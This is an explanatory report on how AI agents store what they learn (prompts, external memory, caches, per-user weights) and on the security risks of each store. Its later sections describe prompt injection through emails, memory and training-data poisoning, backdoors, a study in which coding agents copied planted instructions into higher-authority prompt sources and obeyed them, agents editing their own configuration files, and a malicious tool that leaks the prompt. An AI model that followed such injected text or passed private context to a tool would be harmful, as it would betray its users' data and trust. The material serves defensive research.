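# Context limits, fine-tuning and the security of AI agents that remember their users

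## Context windows and the places an agent can store what it learns

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out a series of steps toward a goal, such as searching the web, editing files or sending messages. A personal agent does this for one user over months, and it becomes more useful as it accumulates that user's preferences, contacts and past decisions. However, a conversation does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by its training, and one call to the model can process only a limited amount of text. The agent must therefore store what it learns either as text that a program later adds to the model's input or in new weights trained from the user's data. The choice affects cost and determines who can tamper with the agent, how far the damage spreads, and whether anyone can find and delete a private fact afterwards.

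### What goes into one call

Language models process text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of one. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026), a proposal for the long-term memory of personal assistants, assumes a user who exchanges 30,000 tokens a day with an assistant. It estimates that a year of these exchanges takes up about 49 MB of plain text, or roughly four and a half bytes per token.

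The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can process in one call. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists what counts toward the limit: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), every message, documents and images, the definitions of the model's tools and the results those tools return, and the model's own output, including its reasoning. The largest windows from Anthropic and OpenAI now hold about a million tokens. Kfir and Kfir's user would fill one in 33 days, and a year's history would fill eleven.

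Each call to the model also starts with no record of earlier calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the whole conversation with every request. To ask a second question, the program sends the first question and its answer along with the new one. Providers can instead store the transcript on their own servers. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date such a feature, still in beta, to 2 November 2026; a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request. Storage shortens the upload, but the earlier text must still enter the model's context. OpenAI's guide to its equivalent feature, *conversation state*, warns that OpenAI bills for all the earlier input tokens in the chain again.

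Statelessness matters for security as well as for cost. The model keeps no record of its own, so it cannot check the history it receives from the program that assembles the prompt. Anthropic tells developers that a program may insert earlier assistant messages that the model never wrote. Only the model's reasoning has some protection. Anthropic verifies it with cryptographic signatures, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 rejects a request if the program has edited an earlier message and then sends back reasoning from a later turn.

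### What a long history costs

Suppose each turn of a conversation adds k tokens. The first request sends k tokens, the second 2k and the nth nk, so n turns send k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n+1)/2 input tokens. After 200 turns of 2,000 tokens each, the conversation is 400,000 tokens long, but the program has sent 40.2 million tokens, which means it has sent each one about a hundred times on average. Doubling the conversation to 400 turns roughly quadruples the total, to 160.4 million. Agents reach these totals faster than people chatting do, because every tool call and its result adds to the history.

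The second cost is memory on the machine that runs the model. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each attention layer computes two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values. To produce the next token, the layer compares a query computed from the latest token with the keys of all the tokens so far, and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values. Recomputing keys and values for the whole text at every step would be wasteful, so the serving software keeps them in a key-value cache. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size per token as

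2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number,

where the 2 counts the key and the value. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number that makes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token, and a million tokens would take about 131 GB. The weights of the same model take 16 GB. Two of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, with 80 GB each, could just hold the weights and the cache together, and they would then be serving a single user. A server that answers many users at once reads the weights once for all of them. It cannot share the caches in that way, Singh points out, because every sequence has its own.

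Newer designs need less cache per token. *Minima-KV*, a 2026 paper on cache compression, calculates that Qwen3.6-27B uses 65,536 bytes per token, half the figure for the much smaller Llama, because only 16 of Qwen's 64 layers use full attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that 15 architectures need between 1.9 GiB and 305 GiB of cache per million tokens. In all the designs that keep some full attention, the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

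Providers reduce the first cost by keeping a prompt's cache for a while after the call. If the next request begins with exactly the same tokens, the server loads the saved state instead of computing it again (Martin 2026, *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*). Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so the 40.2 million tokens above would cost $160.80 without caching. With caching, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to write each of the 400,000 tokens once ($2.00) and a twentieth of the input price to read the other 39.8 million ($7.96), for a total of $9.96 before output charges. Caching also shortens the wait for an answer, by up to about 80% according to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*.

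That sum holds only while the cache lasts. Anthropic keeps a cache for five minutes by default, or an hour at a higher price. For its newer models, OpenAI guarantees cache entries for 30 minutes, or 12 hours at a higher price. A user who returns to the 400,000-token conversation the next morning pays $2.00 to rebuild the cache, instead of the $0.08 it would have cost to read it. The new prompt must also match the cached one exactly from the first token. If a timestamp in the system prompt changes, or a summary replaces old messages, the server recomputes everything after the change. Caching frees no space in the context window. Anthropic, for example, counts cached tokens toward the limit like any others. The model also still generates its answer one token at a time, with the entire history in memory.

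Kfir and Kfir propose storing one cache per past session, which is close to keeping every user's cache permanently. Their calculations show that this would take a lot of storage. A year of use at 30,000 tokens a day produces between 0.34 and 3.6 TB of cache, depending on the model, which is at least 7,000 times the size of the text. Changing the model also makes the stored cache useless, so they keep the text as the record and use the cache to avoid recomputation. They have not yet measured how well such an assistant answers.

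### Four places for state

Storing text takes few resources, but processing it takes a lot of compute. Most designs for long-lived agents therefore either choose which text to put back into the prompt or train the model on the text so that it doesn't need to go back. These designs keep an agent's state in one of four places.

The prompt is the simplest place to store information. It holds the user's current message, the standing instructions, and as much of the earlier conversation as the program resends, either word for word or as a summary (summarizing it is called compaction). Information stored there is lost when the program stops resending it.

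External memory is text, or an index of text, that a program stores outside the model and places in the prompt when it seems relevant. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology on how companies personalise AI systems, describe the usual contents: chat logs, summaries of conversations, and extracted details such as names, locations and preferences. A search by similarity of meaning then picks the entries that fit the current request. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the arrangement as a loop of two steps:

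action = policy(input, read(memory, input), goals)

new memory = update(old memory, input, action, feedback, reward)

The second line is the one that matters for security, because its arguments include the input and the feedback from the agent's surroundings. A web page or a tool's output can therefore end up in memory without the user typing any of it. The stored text then shapes the next action, which shapes the next entry. Du notes that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps afterwards.

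An agent can also store what it learns in a third place, weights trained for one user. Training on the user's data changes either a copy of the model or a small set of extra weights that the server loads only for that user. In May 2025, Sampson and Bogen found that companies mostly trained models for whole groups of users or fields of work, and called training on a single account's history merely "conceivable".

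Many users share the same model weights, so when a company trains its main model on conversations or ratings from the public, one user's data can change the model for everyone else.

*Learning to Remember*, a survey of the field by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), mainly distinguishes memory outside the model from memory in its internal state, and classes key-value caches as internal, along with weights. For questions of tampering, however, a cache belongs with the prompt, since the text and the model determine it. Other cases are harder to classify. Sampson and Bogen describe systems that compress a user's behaviour into a long string of numbers and supply it alongside the prompt. That store is outside the model, but a person who opened it could not tell what it contained.

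The same information can also be stored in several places at once. Suppose a user mentions an illness in a chat. The chat goes into a log, a summariser records the illness in external memory, and months later the company trains a model on the log. Deleting the memory entry doesn't delete the other copies.

### Ways of training on user data

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than the original training used. Each example usually pairs a prompt with a desired answer, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to make the answer's tokens more probable. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and produces a second model as large as the first. Fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B for each user would therefore require another 16 GB of storage per user.

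An adapter avoids this. It is a small set of trained weights added to a frozen model, often one set per user or task. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The server can use one copy of the large model for everyone and swap in each user's adapter.

Prompt tuning freezes the model too. It trains only a few input vectors, which the server places before the prompt. The model processes them like the vectors for ordinary tokens, but they need not correspond to any word, so nobody can read them as instructions.

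Unlike all of these methods, reinforcement learning gets its training signal from scores given to the model's own answers. The algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from an automatic test, a second model or a user who clicks a thumbs-up button. The training can update the full weights or an adapter. A user whose ratings are used in this training can change the model without supplying any text for it to imitate.

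### What can go wrong

Computer security sorts harms by the property they damage. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to some data can read it, and a personal agent breaches it by revealing its user's address to a stranger. Integrity means that only people entitled to change data or behaviour can do so, and it has failed if the agent pays an invoice into a swindler's account. Availability means that the system works when its user needs it, and it is lost if a flood of junk memories makes the agent useless.

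The attack surface is the set of all points at which an attacker can influence a system or read from it. An agent has a wide attack surface because emails, web pages and tool results enter the same prompt as the user's requests. In a prompt injection attack, the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. For example, an email might tell the agent to write the contents of the user's recent invoices into a web address and open that address, which would send them to the attacker's server. Anthropic made this attack harder in October 2026 by changing the page-fetching tool of its managed agents. The tool now opens only addresses that have already appeared in places such as the user's messages or search results, and refuses an address that occurs only in the model's own output.

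Memory poisoning is an attack that puts false facts or instructions into external memory so that they affect later sessions. Suppose the same email says that the user's accountant has changed banks, and the agent saves this as a fact. When the user next asks the agent to pay the accountant, the agent will retrieve the false entry, even though the new conversation contains no hostile email.

In training-data poisoning, an attacker supplies data or feedback that trains the model to behave as the attacker wants. If the behaviour appears only when a trigger is present, such as a rare phrase, it is a backdoor, and tests that do not include the trigger will miss it.

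In data extraction, an attacker queries a model to recover examples from its training data, including private ones, without needing access to the training files. Caches can also leak information, though less of it. OpenAI describes how someone could submit guesses at another user's prompt and watch for cache hits, which would show that the service had already processed matching text. OpenAI does not share caches between organisations and advises developers to give each of their own users a separate cache key.

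Some privacy failures happen without an attacker. Contextual privacy is the norm that information shared for one purpose should not reach people or tasks where it does not belong. A user who mentions a diagnosis so the agent can book a specialist has not agreed to let the agent include the diagnosis in a note to an employer, even though the agent was allowed to store it.

### Five questions for every store

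How serious any of these failures is depends on the store behind it, and five questions bring out the differences.

1. Who can write to it? The answer covers the user, but also anyone whose text or ratings the agent or its training process takes in.
2. Whom does a bad entry reach? It may affect one conversation, one user, or everyone whose requests go to the same weights.
3. How long does it last? A line in a prompt can disappear with the session. A memory entry can survive until someone deletes it, and a trained change may persist until the next training run or beyond.
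4. Can anyone inspect it? A person can read a stored sentence. A weight has no meaning by itself, so an inspector must infer what training put there from the model's behaviour.
5. Can anyone remove it? Removal has to take out the bad or private item, leave the rest intact, and reach the copies.

In a similar comparison of memory systems, Han and colleagues rate stores outside the model as the strongest for tracing where an entry came from, controlling access and logging deletions. They rate internal memory as the weakest for auditing and deletion. These are a survey's general ratings of broad families, and individual designs can differ. A per-user adapter, for example, is as opaque as any other set of weights, but it is a separate file that a company can delete.

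## The 2024 case for fine-tuning agents on user data

Some researchers want to store a user's history in a model's weights, although weights are the hardest store to inspect and clean. He, Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, made the case in *Security of AI Agents* (June 2024). Most of the paper describes ways agents can fail and possible defences, but one part deals with learning. They argue that training on what users do makes an agent better, but also lets one user corrupt the model or extract another user's secrets. As a solution, they propose training a few parameters separately for each user.

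### From chat history to a few trained vectors

He et al. consider it essential that agents learn which actions work, and they see fine-tuning the underlying model on chat history as the most direct way to teach them. OpenAI had recently introduced Temporary Chat, a mode in which it promised not to use the conversation to improve its models. He et al. object to not training at all, because a model that never improves at agent tasks would limit both the agent's intelligence and the user's experience.

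A company could instead give each user a private copy of the model and fine-tune it on that user's history alone. The 2024 paper rejects this because it costs too much and one person supplies too little data.

Another option is to leave the weights alone and put past experience into the prompt. In in-context learning, the program includes examples in the prompt and the model imitates them for that one call. In retrieval-augmented generation, the program searches a store of text and adds what it finds to the prompt. According to the paper, both methods are limited by the length of the context window, which was tight in 2024. GPT-4 Turbo, the stronger of the two models in the paper's experiments, had a window of 128,000 tokens, which a user exchanging 30,000 tokens a day would fill in a little over four days.

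That leaves prompt tuning. He and colleagues write the user's trained input vectors as θ_P. Each is as long as the vector that represents one token inside the model. If θ stands for the model's frozen weights, training searches for the θ_P that minimises

− Σ log p(answer | θ_P, prompt; θ),

where the sum runs over examples from that user's history. In Llama 3.1 8B a token's vector has 4,096 numbers, so twenty trained vectors contain 81,920 numbers and take up about 164 KB at 16 bits each. A full copy of the model is roughly 100,000 times larger.

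The vectors take little storage space, but they cannot hold much. He and colleagues describe the added parameters as a way to remember chat history, but Kfir and Kfir's hypothetical user produces about 49 MB of text a year, 300 times the size of those twenty vectors. The vectors might shift the model toward the user's tone or usual tools, but the agent would still need stored text for most account numbers and appointments. Prompt tuning trains fewer parameters, so the model is less likely to overfit to a few examples, but it does not fix the shortage of user data.

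A company could get more examples by pooling all its users' histories and training one model on them, but pooling exposes users to one another.

### Pollution and leaks

He and colleagues use the term model pollution for the damage chat history can do when it becomes training data. An attacker can cause this damage deliberately, and He and colleagues point out that the usual filters may miss the attack because they check prompts one at a time. Some prompts look harmless individually but could pollute the model once a developer combines them into training text.

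They give no example, but suppose an attacker opens many accounts. In some conversations he calls a certain payment site "the usual one", and in others he thanks the agent for skipping the confirmation step on the usual site. An honest customer could have written any of these messages, but a model trained on hundreds of them might learn to pay through that site without asking, because training adds up their effects in the same weights.

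Pollution can also happen by accident. He and colleagues warn that actions natural in one application may be harmful in another. For example, a user with a folder of scratch files may reasonably teach the agent to delete files without asking, but doing the same on a shared drive could destroy a colleague's work.

The other danger is a privacy leak, which they consider worse for agents than for chatbots because tools request private information. Their example is a banking assistant that analyses a customer's monthly spending. It may request a Social Security number (the US identity number), an account number and a routing number, which it sends to the bank's application. It then passes the raw output back to the model, so the history contains the customer's credentials and a list of purchases. If a developer fine-tunes a model on that history, the model may memorise some of it, and another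 user could recover it by data extraction.

He et al. rely on earlier research into poisoning and memorisation for both dangers. They did not poison a model or extract data from one themselves, though later experiments have measured how poisoned feedback affects a trained model.

### What happened at Samsung

Their one real case is Samsung, which they say banned ChatGPT after an employee gave it confidential code that was "later revealed to the public". News reports from spring 2023 confirm the upload and the ban, but not that the code became public.

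Samsung reportedly began to allow ChatGPT on 11 March 2023, and *The Economist Korea* reported three leaks on 30 March, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incidente 768*. CIO Dive summarised the leaks, which all came from the semiconductor business. One employee entered faulty source code from a program that downloads measurement data, hoping for a fix. Another entered code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. A third transcribed a recording of a company meeting and asked for minutes. Samsung then capped prompts at 1,024 bytes. Tom's Hardware reported that the company also told staff it could not retrieve what they had entered, because the text was now on external servers.

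The ban took effect on 1 May in the division that makes phones and home appliances. The chip division, where the uploads had happened, restricted the tools but did not ban them entirely, according to Kim (2023) in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*. Samsung told staff in a memo that engineers had leaked source code "by uploading it to ChatGPT", in the words of the Taipei Times (2023), which carried Bloomberg's account. In the memo, Samsung mentioned disclosure to other users only as a fear. Jo (2023), in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*, wrote that it was unclear whether the information had reached other users of the chatbot.

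The known breach was therefore the upload, which gave Samsung's secrets to another company. The fear about training had a basis. Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, noted that OpenAI said at the time that it could train on what people typed into ChatGPT. But none of these reports shows that OpenAI trained a model on the code, or that anyone recovered the code from a model. The rules on training also depended on how a customer reached the model. An appendix to *Security of AI Agents* describes OpenAI as collecting what users send to its GPT models in order to develop new ones, but according to CIO Dive, OpenAI did not train on data that businesses sent through its programming interface unless they opted in.

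ChatGPT did leak data between users that March, in an unrelated incident that CIO Dive also described. A bug showed some people the titles of other users' conversations and exposed payment details of 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers. The bug was in the software around the model, so training separate parameters for each user would not have prevented the leak.

### Encrypting what a shared model learns from

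The defences that He and colleagues propose depend on whether the agent keeps its users' data separate. The researchers borrow sessions from web servers, which group one user's requests under an identifier and store each group's data separately. An agent can do the same with its questions and answers. When a session closes, the agent moves the history to long-term storage, where a developer can later use it for fine-tuning.

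An agent without sessions has one model and no reliable way to tell whose data is whose. The paper says such an agent must filter out anything private or malicious before training on user data. To make filtering easier, the paper suggests having the agent ask for sensitive items step by step and mark each one. A program can then replace a marked Social Security number with nine random digits, and the model still learns from the words around it.

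Random digits are useless, however, to an agent that has to give a shop the last four digits of a credit card. For such tasks He and colleagues define an encryption scheme E that survives cutting. For every private text m and all positions i ≤ j,

E(m[i…j]) = E(m)[i…j],

where m[i…j] is the stretch of text from position i to position j. Encrypting a piece of the text gives the same result as cutting that piece from the encrypted text. The model can therefore cut out the last four characters without knowing what they stand for, and a program outside the model decrypts them. For calculations they turn to homomorphic encryption, in which φ(a ⋆ b) = φ(a) ⋆ φ(b) for an operation ⋆ such as addition. The sum of two encrypted numbers is then the encrypted form of their sum.

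The tests measured whether agents can still do their work under these encryption schemes. In the slicing test, the agent encrypted a random string of letters and digits, the model extracted the requested part, and the agent decrypted the answer so it could be compared with the original. In the arithmetic test, the model received a list of encrypted numbers, along with tools for adding and multiplying them, and had to find the sum or product of those at given positions. Another test asked for parts of Social Security numbers, such as the last four digits. Each success rate comes from 100 randomly generated tasks.

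| Task | Model | Encrypted or encoded | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing random strings | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49% | 47% |
| Slicing random strings | GPT-4 Turbo | 55% | 57% |
| Slicing Social Security numbers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38% | 40% |
| Slicing Social Security numbers | GPT-4 Turbo | 38% | 40% |
| Arithmetic | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% | 99% |
| Arithmetic | GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 94% |

He and colleagues conclude that encryption does not substantially reduce usability. The slicing results fit that conclusion, since chance alone can easily produce a gap of two points with 100 tasks per cell. But the models failed about half of these tasks or more even on plain text, so the results are weak evidence of how encryption would affect an agent good enough to use. In arithmetic, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from one failure in 100 to fifteen, which is too large a change to attribute to chance. GPT-4 Turbo's drop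 of five points could be chance.

The slicing test, which He and colleagues call a proof of concept with encoded strings, also used very weak encryption. It relied on a simple substitution cipher, an extension of the "rotate by 13" code, in which each character always becomes the same other character. Their definition requires such a cipher. If the slice is a single character, the equation becomes E(m[i]) = E(m)[i], so under a given key each encrypted character depends only on the character it replaces. Anyone who learns one number and its encrypted form can then decode those digits wherever the same key is used. The established format-preserving encryption that they cite as one solution is stronger because it mixes all the characters of a message together, but it does not allow slicing.

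These tests measured how well a model handles encrypted text in a prompt. None involved training, so they don't show what a model fine-tuned on such text would reveal. Encryption suits data with a fixed format, but an agent booking a specialist has to be able to read the diagnosis. Encryption also doesn't protect against pollution, because the harmful content is an ordinary request that the model has to understand.

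### Separate parameters for each user

He and colleagues recommend prompt tuning for session-aware agents, which know whose history they are learning from. Each user's history trains only that user's prompt vectors, θ_P, so a bad example from one user doesn't change anyone else's. Other users cannot extract the private data in these vectors because the server loads them only for the user they belong to.

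This protection is incomplete, since an outsider can still get text into one chosen victim's training data through the emails, web pages and tool results that a user's history contains alongside the user's own words. The attack would affect fewer people than poisoning a shared model, but it would be harder to notice than a false sentence in a text store because nobody can read the vectors.

He et al. add that prompt tuning "avoids sharing data with the foundation model provider", but that depends on who runs the model. Training θ_P requires passing the user's examples through the frozen model and calculating how the error changes with each number in θ_P. An agent's operator can do this on its own machines if the model's weights are public. If the model is closed, as both models in the paper's experiments were, the provider has to do it and so receives the examples, as well as every later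 prompt.

They trained no user-specific vectors, so they measured neither the benefit nor the protection, although other researchers have since tested weights trained for individual users. Their firmest result is for a different defence, a sandbox, which limits the damage after a model has gone wrong. They built an agent on GPT-3.5 Turbo that could run commands on a computer and gave it 95 malicious tasks. It produced attack commands for 90 of them, and 76 worked. When they ran the agent in a restricted container, the container blocked every attack. A sandbox would also restrain a polluted model, but it would not stop a wrong payment if the agent has permission to make payments.

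### Learning without training

The case for trained parameters rests on the claim that the context window limits the alternatives. This is largely true of in-context learning, because the examples must be in the prompt, but retrieval needs only the relevant part of the history to fit. The user Kfir and Kfir describe produces almost 11 million tokens a year. If the program retrieves twenty passages of 500 tokens each, it adds 10,000 tokens to the prompt, whether the history covers one year or ten. That is less than a tenth of GPT-4 Turbo's window and about 1% of the largest windows today.

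Finding the right passages gets harder as the store grows. Du observes that when a user asks "Why did that crash?", the agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but the sentence most similar to the question may be something else. A larger context window would not fix that. The window does limit retrieval for questions about the whole history, such as how a user's habits have changed over a year. Even then, a program can often summarise the history in stages or calculate the answer from stored records.

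The other premise of He and colleagues is that an agent has to learn actions, but this does not by itself require new weights either. Du describes two systems from 2023 that learned from experience by saving text or code. Reflexion had an agent write a critique of each failed attempt and added the critique to the next prompt. It solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without such critiques. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saved each working routine as a small program with a description and reused it later. It collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents. However, an agent can clearly tell whether it has succeeded in a programming exercise or a game, while a personal assistant seldom finds out whether its email had the right tone.

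Developers seem to have preferred stored text. In his March 2026 survey, Du writes that most deployed agents mainly use stores outside the weights that people can inspect. He calls the combination of a context window and a searchable store the "workhorse" behind most coding assistants, customer-service bots and corporate assistants in production. He gives no count, so this is his own judgement, but it agrees with Sampson and Bogen, who in 2025 called training on a single account's history merely conceivable. Du explains that developers cannot easily find or delete a fact held in the weights, and that they have to fine-tune again to add another.

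### What still favours training

Some of what an agent should learn is hard to put into words, such as how a person declines an invitation, or when they would rather be interrupted than find a mistake later. Nobody can write a rule for these habits as short as "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY", which in Du's example an agent can derive after a user corrects a date format three times. Examples may convey such habits better, but the program has to retrieve suitable ones every time, even when nothing in the request resembles them. Du also reports that external memory can feel "bolted on", with agents ignoring retrieved records or applying them inconsistently, whereas knowledge in the weights is part of how the model answers.

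The other pressure is cost. An agent that makes 200 calls a day and adds 10,000 tokens of memory to each sends two million tokens a day for memory alone. At Claude Opus 5.5's $4 per million input tokens, that is $8 a day, or $2,920 a year for one user. Caching would remove most of that cost if the memory text stayed the same from call to call, but retrieval tends to bring in different passages for different requests. Searching also takes time, typically 200 to 500 milliseconds by Du's estimate.

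Twenty trained vectors would take up twenty positions in the prompt, no matter how long the user's history became. The company would have to pay to train them, and pay again whenever it moved to a new model, because the vectors work only with the model that produced them.

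## Keeping an agent's state in a long prompt

Coding agents show how much developers can do without training a model on its users' data. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI edit a software project's files and run commands on the user's computer without changing the model's weights. The harness, the program that calls the model, must therefore rebuild the prompt for every call and include everything the model needs to know about the user, the project and the job so far.

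### How the prompt fills up

Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, follows a sample session in which a user asks for a fix to a login bug. Claude Code loads 7,850 tokens before the user types anything. More than half are Anthropic's system prompt. The rest include the user's preferences for all projects, the project's instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md, notes that Claude wrote in earlier sessions, and one-line descriptions of the available skills. Skills are files of instructions for particular kinds of task, and the full text of a skill enters the prompt only when the model uses it.

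The user's request adds 45 tokens. To fix the bug, the agent then reads four source files (6,900 tokens), searches the code (600) and runs the tests (1,200). Reading a file can also load more instructions, because a project may have rules that apply only to certain folders. By the end, the session has added 14,375 tokens to the original 7,850, and 85 of the added tokens come from the user's two requests. The user sees little of this, because the terminal shows a line such as "Read auth.ts" while the model gets the entire file.

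A subagent, which is a second series of model calls with its own context window, slows this growth. In the sample session, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result. It starts with the project's instructions but not the conversation's history or the main agent's notes.

Codex builds its prompt in a similar way. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that each item has a role, which tells the model how much weight to give it. From highest to lowest, the roles he lists are system, developer, user and assistant. OpenAI's server begins the prompt with a system message, the definitions of the tools and the instructions for the chosen model. Codex then adds:

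1. a developer message that describes the sandbox and explains when to ask the user for permission;
2. any developer instructions from the user's configuration file;
3. a user message with standing instructions from several files, the more specific ones last;
4. a user message that names the current folder and the command shell;
5. the user's request.

The sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

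If the model outputs a tool call to run a command, Codex runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead. Bolin notes that one request from the user could lead to hundreds of tool calls, which might be enough to fill the context window.

### Window sizes and compaction

As of late 2026, Anthropic lists a context window of one million tokens for its Fable models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and later, and Opus 4.6 and later. The older Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 have 200,000, according to *Claude Code Context Window* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Unblocked. OpenAI's largest windows also hold about a million tokens. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro held roughly two million, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

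A model may work less well with a full context window than with a short prompt. Anthropic advises users to compact a session "when context starts affecting performance", but gives no figure for when that happens. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, quotes a possible explanation from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei said that a company may train a model on shorter texts than it later lets users send, and then "maybe you get these degradations". If he is right, developers cannot infer from the size of a window how reliably the model uses all of it, and have to test that on their own tasks.

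Both harnesses compact long sessions automatically. Unblocked puts the threshold at roughly 967,000 tokens for Claude models with a million-token window, and users can set a lower one. Claude Code then replaces the conversation with a summary. It keeps the user's requests, the main technical concepts, the files the agent examined or changed (with important snippets of code), errors and their fixes, and unfinished work. It drops the full tool output and the intermediate reasoning. In Anthropic's sample session, compaction reduces the prompt from 22,225 tokens to 9,125:

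| Part of the prompt | Tokens before | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 4,200 | Unchanged |
| Claude's notes from earlier sessions | 680 | Loaded again |
| Description of the computer and folder | 280 | Loaded again |
| Names of outside tools | 120 | Loaded again |
| Descriptions of skills | 450 | Dropped |
| User's instructions for all projects | 320 | Loaded again |
| Project's instructions | 1,800 | Loaded again |
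| Conversation, files and tool output | 14,375 | Summary of 1,725 tokens |

The sample assumes a summary is 12% as long as the text it replaces. In a real session, Claude Code would also restore some material. It re-reads the session's most recently modified files, up to five, but gives only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens. It also restores the skills the model has used, up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total.

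When the conversation is summarized, rules for a particular folder disappear until the agent next opens a matching file, and a rule that the user typed into the chat survives only if the summary includes it. If a user says early on that the agent must never touch the live database and the summary omits this, the agent continues without the rule. If the user had written the rule in the project's main CLAUDE.md file, the harness would have reloaded it from disk.

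Codex originally worked in much the same way, starting the new prompt with the model's summary. OpenAI has since moved compaction to its own server, which returns a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. According to Bolin, the encrypted item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Users cannot read it, so they cannot check what it contains. In that respect it resembles trained weights more than stored text, although it applies to only one conversation.

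Developers can also free space by clearing old tool results, without summarising anything. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that does this once the conversation passes a certain length.

### Trusted and untrusted text in one prompt

The system prompt, the user's request and a stranger's web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, in which labels mark the role of each piece of text. The large providers train their models to favour instructions with higher-ranked roles, and tool output ranks near or at the bottom because anyone might have written it. However, a model can still follow a lower-ranked instruction over a higher-ranked one, and the training helps only if the harness gives each piece of text the right role.

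Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, examined how 12 agents do this, among them Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw. Their September study describes every source of text in a prompt as a triple S = (s, ρ, σ), where s is the content, ρ its role and σ its scope. The scope can be one session, one project or everything the user does with the agent. A context privilege escalation happens when text from an attacker's source S_j ends up in another source S_k such that

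ρ_k > ρ_j or σ_k > σ_j.

Text in a higher role has more authority over the model, and it lasts longer if its scope is wider. Tool output normally lasts only for the session, but an instruction file in a project loads whenever the agent starts in that project, and a file in the user's home folder may load in every project.

The study considers two kinds of attacker. One controls content that the agent reads, such as a web page or a proposed code change. The other publishes a tool or skill that the user installs. Neither has access to the user's computer, and the study assumes that the user, the agent's vendor and the model's provider are honest.

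To map the sources, Li and colleagues built a program that plants a random string in each suspected source and intercepts the request to the model to see where the string appears. It confirmed 282 sources, ranging from 15 in Claude Code to 41 in OpenClaw, and 183 of them (65%) enter the prompt with the system role. Some of these contain text that is not obviously an instruction, such as the recent commit messages (programmers' short descriptions of their changes) that Claude Code adds to the system prompt. If a project's owner uses Claude Code to review a stranger's proposed change, the stranger's commit messages can enter the system prompt before the owner has accepted anything. Codex and Claude Code give a project's instruction file the user role, while six of the other agents give it the system role.

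The researchers then tested 1,761 paths from a source with a lower role or narrower scope to one with a higher role or wider scope. In the first run, the lower source contained text instructing the agent to copy an instruction into the higher one. The program then deleted the original text, restarted the agent with an unrelated request, and checked whether the copied instruction loaded and whether the model obeyed it.

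| Agent | Model | Paths | Instruction loaded | Model obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 127 | 92 (72%) | 80 (63%) |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 51 | 36 (71%) | 31 (61%) |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 40 (78%) | 40 (78%) |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 102 | 82 (80%) | 65 (64%) |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 468 | 225 (48%) | 222 (47%) |
| All 12 agents | GPT-5.5 | 1,761 | 1,315 (75%) | 1,034 (59%) |

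These percentages measure the share of paths through the software, not the chance that a real attack succeeds. The copied instructions asked for something harmless, such as a greeting, and a model might refuse a harmful request delivered the same way. But the program wrote simple instructions, and Li and colleagues expect a skilled attacker to do better. The choice of model made little difference overall. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini followed the instructions on 1,028 paths, almost as many as GPT-5.5.

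Li and colleagues reported the problems to the vendors or maintainers of all 12 agents, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have since released versions that reduce the risk. The researchers also want vendors to publish a manifest of every source that can enter the prompt, with its role and scope. When users let the agents act without approval, ten of the 12 could change their own configuration files, while Claude Code and Aider still asked first.

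Closing a session removes hostile text that exists only in the conversation. Compaction may remove it too, because it drops full tool output, but the summary could also carry over a hostile instruction as if it were part of the task. Attackers poison saved memories by getting hostile text into a file that the harness loads at the start, so the text comes back even after the session is closed or compacted.

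### Leaking the prompt through a tool

A long prompt is also worth stealing, since it may hold the user's requests, the conversation history and private files. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) shows how a malicious tool can obtain this material. A tool usually receives only the arguments that the model passes to it, so a weather tool might receive only the name of a city. In the attack, the tool's name and description make it look like the natural choice for any task and make the context look like a required input. The model then passes the context to the tool, whose code can send it to the attacker.

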